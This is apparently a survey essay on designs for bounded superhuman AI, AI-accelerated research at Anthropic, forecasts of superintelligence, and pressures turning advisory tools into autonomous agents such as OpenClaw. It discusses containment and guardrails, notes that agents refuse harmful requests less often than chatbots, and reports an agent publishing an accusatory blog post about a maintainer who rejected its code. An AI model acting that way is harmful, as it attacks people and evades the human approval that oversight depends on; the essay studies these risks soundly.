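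Potash found that, within every model, more inconsistent answers tended to have larger errors. A guardrail could therefore refer a decision to a person whenever its own estimates disagree, without knowing the true answer.

### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft's version is much less specific. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes very advanced AI that stays under human control and tends to focus on particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy. Mustafa Suleyman leads the Microsoft team trying to build it.

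His main example of superhuman performance is MAI-DxO, software that coordinates other AI models. It solved 85 percent of the diagnostic Case Challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at most. The result is impressive because these cases are exceptionally hard, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would do with ordinary patients, for whom the best decision is often to wait or to do no more tests.

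Suleyman wants "real restrictions on autonomy" but doesn't specify which actions would need approval or how the parts of a larger system would fit together. His first proposed use is a companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. A diagnostic system that advises a doctor fits his description well, but the companion does not, because it would need to be broad, and getting things done for someone usually requires some freedom to act. Whether a Microsoft product is humanist in his sense depends more on which fields it covers and what it can do without approval than on its name.

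Suleyman admits that nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. He expects a focus on particular fields to make containment easier. Yet he promises AI that serves people's interests whatever the state of safety and alignment research. If that research fails, the limits on autonomy and breadth have to provide all the protection, and he leaves those limits vague.

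### Specialization for efficiency

Two proposals from early 2026 favor specialization mainly because it saves resources. Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to beat humans at anything humans do and learn useful tasks that humans can't. Its superhuman ability is learning, which they would measure by how fast a system acquires a new skill.

Goldfeder and colleagues would limit the range of tasks each system handles. Training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at them, because the tasks share the network's limited capacity. They would therefore use one system to predict how proteins fold and another to fold laundry. They expect these systems to learn general patterns from unlabeled data, plan using an internal model of the world, and work together where engineers have designed them to.

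This is a weak safety measure. If a system can surpass people in a new field after a week of training, its current skills are a poor guide to what it could do next month. Developers could freeze a system before releasing it because, as Drexler notes, learning a skill is distinct from using it. But a frozen system would lose the quick adaptation that the proposal is meant to achieve.

The efficiency argument has also become harder to make since general models caught up with specialized ones in mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send each input to a specialized subset of their parameters. This internal specialization may well explain part of their success, but it doesn't restrict what users can ask the models to do.

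*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes societies of small language models, each with superhuman skill in one field. Another small model with broader knowledge, the orchestrator, would split up a question, send the parts to the relevant models, and let them reconcile their answers.

Belova and colleagues argue that current language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have precise formal structures. For other fields, they would first build a structure, such as a map of medical facts and how they relate, and use it to generate training examples. They expect this society of models to use far less energy than one giant model and to work on phones, because only the models needed for a question would run.

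The weak points are the maps and the orchestrator. Medical facts are easier to map than what a frightened mother wants from her last home. If the orchestrator sent the daughter's question about care homes to experts on housing and law but not medicines, nobody would notice that a new drug might have caused the falls.

The society as a whole would also have few limits. Belova and colleagues expect it to approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model unnecessary. Expert models that run on people's own phones would be as hard to recall as any other downloaded model.

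### Designing a drug

Suppose a company wants a drug that slows scarring in the lungs. Under Drexler's design, a literature service might rank 30 proteins that could be driving the disease, and then stop. Scientists choose one, and a design service gets 24 hours of computing to propose molecules that block it. It returns 5,000. Separate critics reject molecules that look toxic or too hard to make, which leaves 40. A chemist approves 12, and the laboratory's ordering system only accepts orders that the chemist has signed.

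If tests show that several of the 12 molecules unexpectedly kill healthy cells, a development service can use the results to train a better toxicity critic. An engineer tests the new critic on old cases and decides whether to use it. People approve the target, the molecules to make and any new service, and would also have to approve a trial in patients.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes a similar division of work. Scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI reviews hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to each result. Human approval adds relatively little time because biomedical tests are so slow. An hour of review adds about 0.2 percent to a three-week test, whereas approvals could take up most of the time in a software project.

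LawZero (2025) also names drug discovery as a use for Scientist AI. Under this design, the scientists could ask whether one of the molecules is likely to damage the liver. The Explainer suggests that it might build up in liver cells. The Predictor gives this a probability of 30 percent, and puts the chance of damage at 50 percent if the molecule builds up and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is

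$$0.3(0.5) + 0.7(0.05) = 0.185$$

or 18.5 percent. The scientists can see that most of the risk depends on one question, so they test for buildup first. If a reliable test rules it out, the risk falls to 5 percent. If the test confirms it, the risk rises to 50 percent, and they would probably drop the molecule.

Here people take every action. If the company later lets an agent order the chemicals, the Predictor can check each order and block those it rates as too risky. The chemist's signature is still worth keeping, because the Predictor may mistakenly allow an order that is too risky.

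Both designs also have a problem when the company picks the best of 5,000 molecules by score, because it will favor ones that the critic or the Predictor has overrated, even if the Predictor is honest. Quantilizers are meant to reduce this problem. Neither design by itself stops someone from using it to look for a poison.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
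|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | Low for each service, possibly high for the whole | Narrow services that together cover nearly everything | Superhuman where a task needs it |
| Scientist AI | None in the Predictor, some in any agent that uses it | Any subject | Superhuman, with no cap |
| Humanist superintelligence | Restricted, but by an unspecified amount | Mostly one field at a time, except for the companion | Superhuman in chosen fields |
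| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No specific limit | Narrow in use, but able to learn any useful task | Superhuman, especially at learning |
| Societies of domain-specific models | No specific limit | Narrow models that together approach AGI's breadth | Superhuman in each field |

None of these designs caps intelligence, and in most of them the complete system is general or could become so. Low autonomy usually keeps them out of the area of Aguirre's diagram where all three circles overlap, but whoever connects the parts can make the system more autonomous. A short program could query Scientist AI for the action that would most increase a company's profits, carry out that action, and repeat. The Predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would act to increase profits. The safety proof doesn't cover such a system, so its safety would depend on the guardrail and on who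 is allowed to remove it.

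## How likely general superhuman AI is, and how soon

People who predict superintelligence often conflate the claims that AI will exceed the best humans in many fields, that it will do so in nearly all fields, and that it will do so by a wide margin. Bostrom's definition requires all three. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the margin could be as large as ours over frogs or fieldmice.

Stockfish, AlphaFold and the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that the first claim is already true, but they don't establish the other two. For those to come true, present methods must keep improving, or AI must find better ones. Skill must also spread from work that a computer can check to work that it can't, and developers must have enough computing power, data and time for experiments.

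### AI that helps to build AI

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders use figures like this to follow what laboratories are doing.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most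 of the task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

Claude was grading Claude's work, which is an obvious weakness. The jump may also look more sudden than it was, because the estimate counts tasks in which Claude's share of the work passes a threshold. If the threshold were 70 percent and Claude's share of a typical task rose from 60 to 75 percent in six months, most tasks would cross it in that time, even though Claude's contribution had grown by only a quarter.

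METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI, a research group, uses to track AI capabilities. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

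METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace across different methods, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the speedup. If AI did contribute that much and the pace did double, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

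Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers did report "signs of life".

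When researchers work faster, progress speeds up by less, because they still have to wait for experiments, and how much less is disputed. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suggested that its staff had become about four times as productive, and that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. The gains METR measured might be an early stage of much faster progress if Redwood is right, but would be harder to repeat if Anthropic is.

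### When progress feeds on itself

Better models speed up research, but each advance may need more research than the last. Whether AI-assisted research turns into an intelligence explosion depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to build a generation of models. The new models cut the time needed for a given amount of research by 30 percent, but the next generation takes 20 percent more research. It will then take 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as long, or about ten months. If both figures stayed the same, each generation would arrive sooner than the one before, and an endless series of them would take only

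$$\frac{12}{1 - 0.84} = 75 \text{ months}$$

Something would stop this acceleration long before the end. If the next generation needs 50 percent more research instead of 20, the multiplier is 1.05, and each generation takes slightly longer than the last. So a modest difference in how fast research gets harder determines whether progress explodes or gradually slows.

Nobody knows which side of that line AI research is on. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, warned in January that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. The METR assessment is the kind of evidence CSET wanted more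 of, but one year of data from one company can't settle the question.

### From checkable work to open-ended work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI's success in mathematics shows what is about to happen in AI research. His article *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) discusses an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while laboratories mostly want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone knows why it works. A system that tries thousands of small ideas would therefore be more useful to a laboratory than to a mathematics department.

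That is a good argument about the part of AI research that tries to improve a measurable score, though it is less persuasive about choosing which score to improve. A laboratory can see at once whether a change has lowered its model's error on a test, but it may take years to learn whether the test measured anything people wanted.

Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Day-to-day research is largely a chain of such choices, so small gains can add up. However, Anthropic was testing its own model on its own research.

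In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that differed by at least two points and whose scores the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

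The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and two other leading models were near the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people, partly because Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

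The two tests measure different kinds of judgment. Anthropic's test had Claude choose the next step in work already under way, while TASTE had a model pick the better of two projects before anyone had tried either. TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. That seems unlikely to explain scores near chance, because such a model should still agree with experts on most of the easy cases. The percentages from the two tests can't be compared directly, but models seem to be getting better at short-range choices in research. There is less evidence so far that they can judge a whole project in advance.

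Forecasting falls in between, because forecasts can be checked against events, but sometimes only after months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of the ten best AI forecasters and ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although humans still took the top four individual places. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions, but notes that we don't yet know how far this extends to other questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

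This is the best evidence that skill can spread to messier subjects. However, developers can practice on old questions with known answers, and there is no similar archive of good decisions about which safety research to fund.

Agents also struggle with long projects. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reported on a test in which agents had to turn a research idea into working code and write up the results. The best agent often completed 60 to 70 percent of the required steps but finished only 3 percent of the projects perfectly. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 70 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all ten about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it would complete all ten about 60 percent of the time. Improvement on individual steps can therefore raise a low whole-project score suddenly, so such scores are a poor guide to how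 far away success is.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also concedes that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Tests like these mostly miss this weakness. An office worker gradually learns which supplier is always late and which manager hates long emails. A model that can't learn such things on the job may stay worse than people at ordinary work, however well it does in mathematics. Patel answers that AI research can advance without this ability and may then produce it.

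### Computing power, data and experiments

AI companies are buying enormous amounts of computing power. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel, discusses total spending of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade and whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates and bankrupt some countries. Money may therefore run short before engineers run out of ways to use it. Computing power is already scarce, and the companies that earn the most from it can outbid everyone else, so a general shortage would slow the leading laboratories last.

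Laboratories make more progress with the same chips when they choose better experiments. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would hit sharply diminishing returns without better choices, and *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses this prediction to explain why skill at choosing experiments deserves more study. If models keep improving at this skill, laboratories could save a good deal of computing.

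AI can't eliminate all the time needed to develop new models. Suppose a generation of models takes 12 months, four of which go to a final training run. Even if AI eliminated the other eight months, the laboratory would move only three times as fast unless it could also shorten that run. Smaller models or more efficient training could do so, but each such improvement would need testing at full size.

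Data is another obstacle to general superhuman AI. In mathematics and programming, models can write their own practice problems and have a computer mark the answers, but they can't do that in medicine or in most of politics and management. For an AI to exceed people in those fields, it would have to learn far more from each real case than current systems do, or people would have to let it gather experience at work.

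### Forecasts and their record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

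| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
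| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most but gave only a 7 percent chance that the last of these would happen by the end of 2027. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

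Forecasters did better in an earlier check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were fairly close on two other tests and 20 points too low on one of hacking skill. They did reasonably well over 2025 and then missed much of what happened in 2026, as we would expect if progress sped up and they had extrapolated from the slower years.

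There are two reasons not to make every forecast several years earlier. Nearly all the scored questions concern checkable tasks or revenue, where AI has done best. Forecasters have also predicted AI progress too early before, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

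Some informed people now expect superhuman AI sooner than they did, and Patel is a recent example. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Fast progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

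Others who have seen the same evidence disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the views of the researcher Ege Erdil and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an interview with Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, who gives a third estimate.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
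|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
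| 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | AI able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks | 50% by 2047 |

These forecasts are about different events, so we can't average them. They also aren't independent, since most of the recent ones rely on the same few reports from the same few companies. The survey that Rendall and colleagues cite is the broadest but also the oldest, and many researchers have since moved their estimates earlier. Still, Erdil is the most cautious of the recent forecasters here, and a 20 percent chance of such an event within about two years is high enough to plan for. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge.

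Kokotajlo's and Erdil's shorter-term predictions will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Newport's skeptical case

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the debate over superhuman AI is a distraction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build such machines or even whether they are possible. If they are, he says, we are "many, many key technical innovations away", and making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He thinks laboratories avoid this difficulty by claiming that their models will produce the missing innovations, a recycled idea that he says futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

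Newport may well be right that size alone isn't enough, but Todd lists three other sources of progress that laboratories are relying on: rewarding models for correct results, letting them reason for longer, and building software that turns them into agents. All three have kept working so far. Newport published his essay in early September, and Todd points out that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Those results make it harder to say with confidence what current methods can't do, though they don't show that the methods lead to superintelligence.

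The number of missing innovations is also of little use for predicting dates unless we know how fast they arrive. If ten are missing and researchers find one every two years, finding them all will take 20 years. At twice that pace it will take ten years, and at ten times the pace, two. METR's assessment is evidence that AI has already raised the pace, at least on well-specified tasks, though Newport dismisses the idea that it could. The idea's age doesn't count against it, because Anthropic has a machine that can write code and Good didn't.

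Newport's case still holds in part, because the speedup METR measured comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, and nobody has shown that a model can produce one of the key innovations he has in mind without them. If AI needs an innovation of that kind to learn on the job or to judge research before the results are in, faster experiments may not be enough to find it. His case would gain support if AI's help with research kept growing while its weaknesses persisted, and would lose support if an AI system, working alone, invented a training method that other laboratories adopted.

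### Many fields, nearly all fields, and a wide margin

The evidence that AI will exceed people in nearly all fields is suggestive but incomplete. General models have improved at many things together, AI forecasters now match professionals, and Claude has become better at choosing the next step in research. But current models judge proposals poorly, finish few long projects without a mistake, and learn little from doing a job. These weaknesses all involve slow or unclear feedback, which suggests a common cause. One breakthrough might therefore remove several of them at once, but they might all remain until someone finds it. A probability between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's is a defensible guess for the next few years, though any more precise figure depends mostly on a judgment about that one obstacle.

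It is even harder to establish that AI will surpass humans by a wide margin, because the room for improvement beyond the best humans varies by field. Mathematics has no obvious ceiling, and AI is already doing things there that nobody had managed. Forecasting has a limit, since no amount of intelligence can predict a fair roll of the dice, and the near-tie between AI and professionals may mean that both are approaching that limit on standard questions. In care or diplomacy, much depends on what other people decide to do. AI could eventually exceed humans in nearly every field, with an enormous lead in mathematics and software but only a small one in the rest.

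A system far ahead of humans only in software would fall short of Bostrom's definition, but it might not be much safer. It could speed up AI research and break into the computers that are supposed to contain it.

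## Whether a bounded assistant would stay bounded

Developers can already build a bounded assistant, but keeping it bounded may be harder because the people who sell and use it will often have reasons to loosen its limits. For example, a manager who is tired of approving forty emails a day may be able to turn off the approval requirement by changing one setting.

### Tools in place of agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for AI that only advises in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute, now called MIRI, was working on how to make a powerful agent safe, and Karnofsky thought it had neglected this easier option.

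Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some result. The tool then explains its calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. Karnofsky expected a tool with general intelligence to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, since it would have no motive to trick anyone.

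Yudkowsky replied later that year that "just make suggestions" is much easier to say than to program. A system that explains its plans has to choose what to tell the user, and it can choose badly. People would also be unable to check some answers, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cancer-curing protein. He also denied that software normally waits for permission; a car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver. In his view, programs request human advice mainly where people can still do something the program can't, and such cases will become rarer as AI improves.

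Karnofsky's proposal included a way for a tool to become an agent. If the tool needed more data, it would suggest how to collect it, and developers could drop particular review steps once the system had handled them well. Each removal might be sensible, but an assistant that started with twelve approval steps and lost one a month would have none after a year.

Karnofsky later became less confident in the idea, as part of a wider change of mind he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). The longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the technical reason that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

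### Gwern's argument

In the same year the pseudonymous writer Gwern published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that people won't keep AI in the role of a tool for long. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents act faster than people can approve their actions.
2. Systems that choose their own data, computations and experiments learn better.
3. So users and developers will prefer agents.

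Commenters had already raised the point about speed in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum discussion of the 2012 post. Gwern made it more precise with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If approval takes a fraction h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

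which can never exceed 1/h. Suppose the office assistant takes nine minutes to research and write an email, and the manager takes one minute to approve it. Skipping approval would save a tenth of the time. If a newer assistant is 100 times as fast, it finishes in about five seconds, and the manager's minute is 92 percent of the total. Skipping approval would now make the process twelve times as fast. The better the assistant gets, the more tempting it is to stop checking its work.

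People can also become a source of errors. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, the humans' own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. As in the off-switch game, human approval helps only while people stop more bad actions than good ones.

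The speed premise is true, but speed matters more for some tasks than others. A trading firm that waits a second may lose the trade, while a supplier won't notice that an email arrived a minute late. The manager can also limit checks to emails that mention prices. So the argument applies fully to work done in seconds against a competitor, but much less to planning a mother's move into care.

The premise about learning is less obvious. Suppose a system has to find the cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 above which a machine part fails. It would need roughly 100 randomly chosen examples to locate the cutoff to within a point, but only about seven if it can choose which part to test next and always picks the middle of the remaining range. Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, which learned first from records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent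 can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

These examples show that freedom to act helps during training, but not that the finished system needs the same freedom. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times without acting outside the game, and its owners could then use it only to suggest moves. A developer might let a medical model choose which case to study next and still release it as an adviser. The premise is more troubling for systems that must keep learning while in use, because their training happens through their work.

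Gwern's conclusion about preferences rests partly on what people want from AI. A person who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would be happy not to drive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that companies build agents because customers want them. Even a system that only gives advice might recommend being allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the AI itself is one of the resources the plan can use. If the manager asks how to spend less time on email, an excellent answer is to let the assistant send it.

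Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. This is a large concession, because it means that adoption is not inevitable and depends on how strong the opposing forces are.

### Strategic decisions

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but he sees little pressure to hand over strategy. Strategic decisions take longer, the stakes are higher, and people often disagree about what counts as success. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a person could quickly choose among them. People can also approve a fast response in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy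 allows a counterstrike within minutes. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

This argument is convincing for people who value their authority, such as presidents and chief executives, who have usually worked hard to get it. But the office manager isn't attached to the inbox and would gladly give it up.

Small decisions can also add up to a strategy that nobody chose. Suppose the office assistant decides which of 20 suppliers to answer first, and it favors those that reply quickly. After a year the slower suppliers may have stopped bidding, leaving the company dependent on the remaining five. The manager never chose this outcome, even if they made every strategic decision themselves. Google Maps has a similar effect on traffic. As Gwern points out, each driver is free to ignore its directions, but so many follow them that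 it changes which streets are congested.

### From the chat window to OpenClaw

ChatGPT was close to Karnofsky's tool when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It produced text, and the user decided what to do with it. During 2023 OpenAI let it search the web and run code. In 2024 OpenAI gave it memory between conversations, and Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. In 2025 the leading companies sold agents that worked on a task for long stretches without help. The companies added each ability to a chat product that people already used.

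The same change took place inside the laboratories. Anthropic's estimates of Claude's role in its research give Drexler's view some support, since people still supervised the work. But how quickly Claude came to lead more of the research fits Gwern's argument better.

Safety training has not fully kept up with the shift from chatbots to agents. A model complies with harmful requests more often as an agent than as a chatbot, perhaps because developers have mostly taught models to refuse in conversation. A company that connects a well-behaved chatbot to a browser may therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though its refusals now matter more.

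OpenClaw is the clearest case of users choosing autonomy for themselves. It is free software that runs on a person's own device, connects to a language model and takes instructions through messaging apps. In *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built the first prototype in an hour, and describes the result as a kind of digital employee. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. By August 26, nine months after it began, it had about 388,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 81,000 copies made by other developers. Neither figure counts users, and many people who star a project never run it. Still, that is a lot of interest in software that asks for access to its user's email,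 calendar and messages.

Willison (2026) describes an early incident that resulted from that access. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a popular charting program, rejected a small code change from an agent apparently running on OpenClaw. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. A chatbot could have written the same post for a programmer, but the programmer would have had to decide to publish it.

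Institutions tried to limit the use of OpenClaw, with mixed results. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted it at banks and state agencies, while several local governments offered support to companies building on it. Microsoft's chief executive compared it to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a guide for heads of corporate security, warns that employees may adopt it whether or not their security chiefs approve.

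Gwern's claim about preferences has therefore held up well for assistants that handle messages and code. The events provide less evidence on the claim that agents learn better. Rewarding models for correct results improved both their reasoning and their ability to act, but the most impressive mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that mostly answered a question and stopped.

OpenClaw's development also suggests a way to keep some limits. A user who has to approve every request will soon be tempted to switch to "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for approval. The OpenClaw project describes a third option, in which separate software checks each action. This check can run nearly as fast as the agent, so removing it saves little time. The software will make mistakes, as a busy manager does, but boredom won't make it less reliable.

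### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that someone other than the user controls the limits. But users control the limits on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The download doesn't include the limits in the developer's own software, and further training can weaken the limits trained into the model. OpenClaw already works with open models such as DeepSeek's, so a person can run an agent that no company can limit.

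Open models are not far behind the best closed ones, so whatever a leading company refuses to let its model do today, somebody can probably do with an open model within about a year. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model makes the limit harder to remove, but not impossible. The largest open models need expensive computers, which keeps some people from running them at home but wouldn't stop a criminal group that can rent a server.

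Removing an assistant's limits can cause serious harm even if very few people do it. If ten million people download a model and one in 10,000 of them turns it into a tool for fraud, 1,000 people will be using it that way. Careful defaults would still protect most users from accidents, such as a deleted database or a mistaken payment, because most users keep the settings they are given.

Open models can make some limits more secure. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers, with no internet connection, doesn't have to worry that the developer will add a browser in the next update. Limits that other institutions enforce, such as a bank's 24-hour hold on every payment, still work whichever model requests the payment.

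### Where limits have held

Other industries have kept people in control of machines for decades, even though removing the people would save money. Autopilots fly airliners for most of each journey, but regulators still require at least two pilots. Gwern doubts that the pilots make flying safer on balance, since human error now causes most accidents. If that is right, the rule is even stronger evidence that a limit can survive pressure, although there is less reason to keep it.

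Medicine has a different kind of limit, one set by law. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, the United States passed a law in 1962 that requires companies to show that a new medicine works before they sell it. Companies could earn more by selling sooner, and they have often argued for faster approval, but the requirement still stands. Drexler points out that law and institutional rules require human oversight of much biomedical research, so oversight is part of the task. An AI that skipped it would not finish sooner, because the result would be unusable.

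California has both loosened and tightened its limits on self-driving cars. Companies need permission to test the cars with a person at the wheel, then to test them without one, and then to carry paying passengers. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. A rival, Waymo, continued to expand. Its cars no longer need a human driver, but they still drive only in approved areas.

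Stock trading firms went further and gave up human approval of each trade because it was too slow. In 2012, one of them, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software. But American rules already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, and regulators fined Knight for having inadequate ones. Gwern uses the case to show why people stop approving each action. It also shows that limits on a system's effects can remain after limits on its autonomy are removed, provided that somebody enforces them.

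Liability keeps a person involved in much office work. Lawyers, for example, still sign their filings because a court will hold them responsible whatever software they used. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The signature didn't guarantee that anyone had checked the brief, since the lawyers had approved it without confirming that the cases existed.

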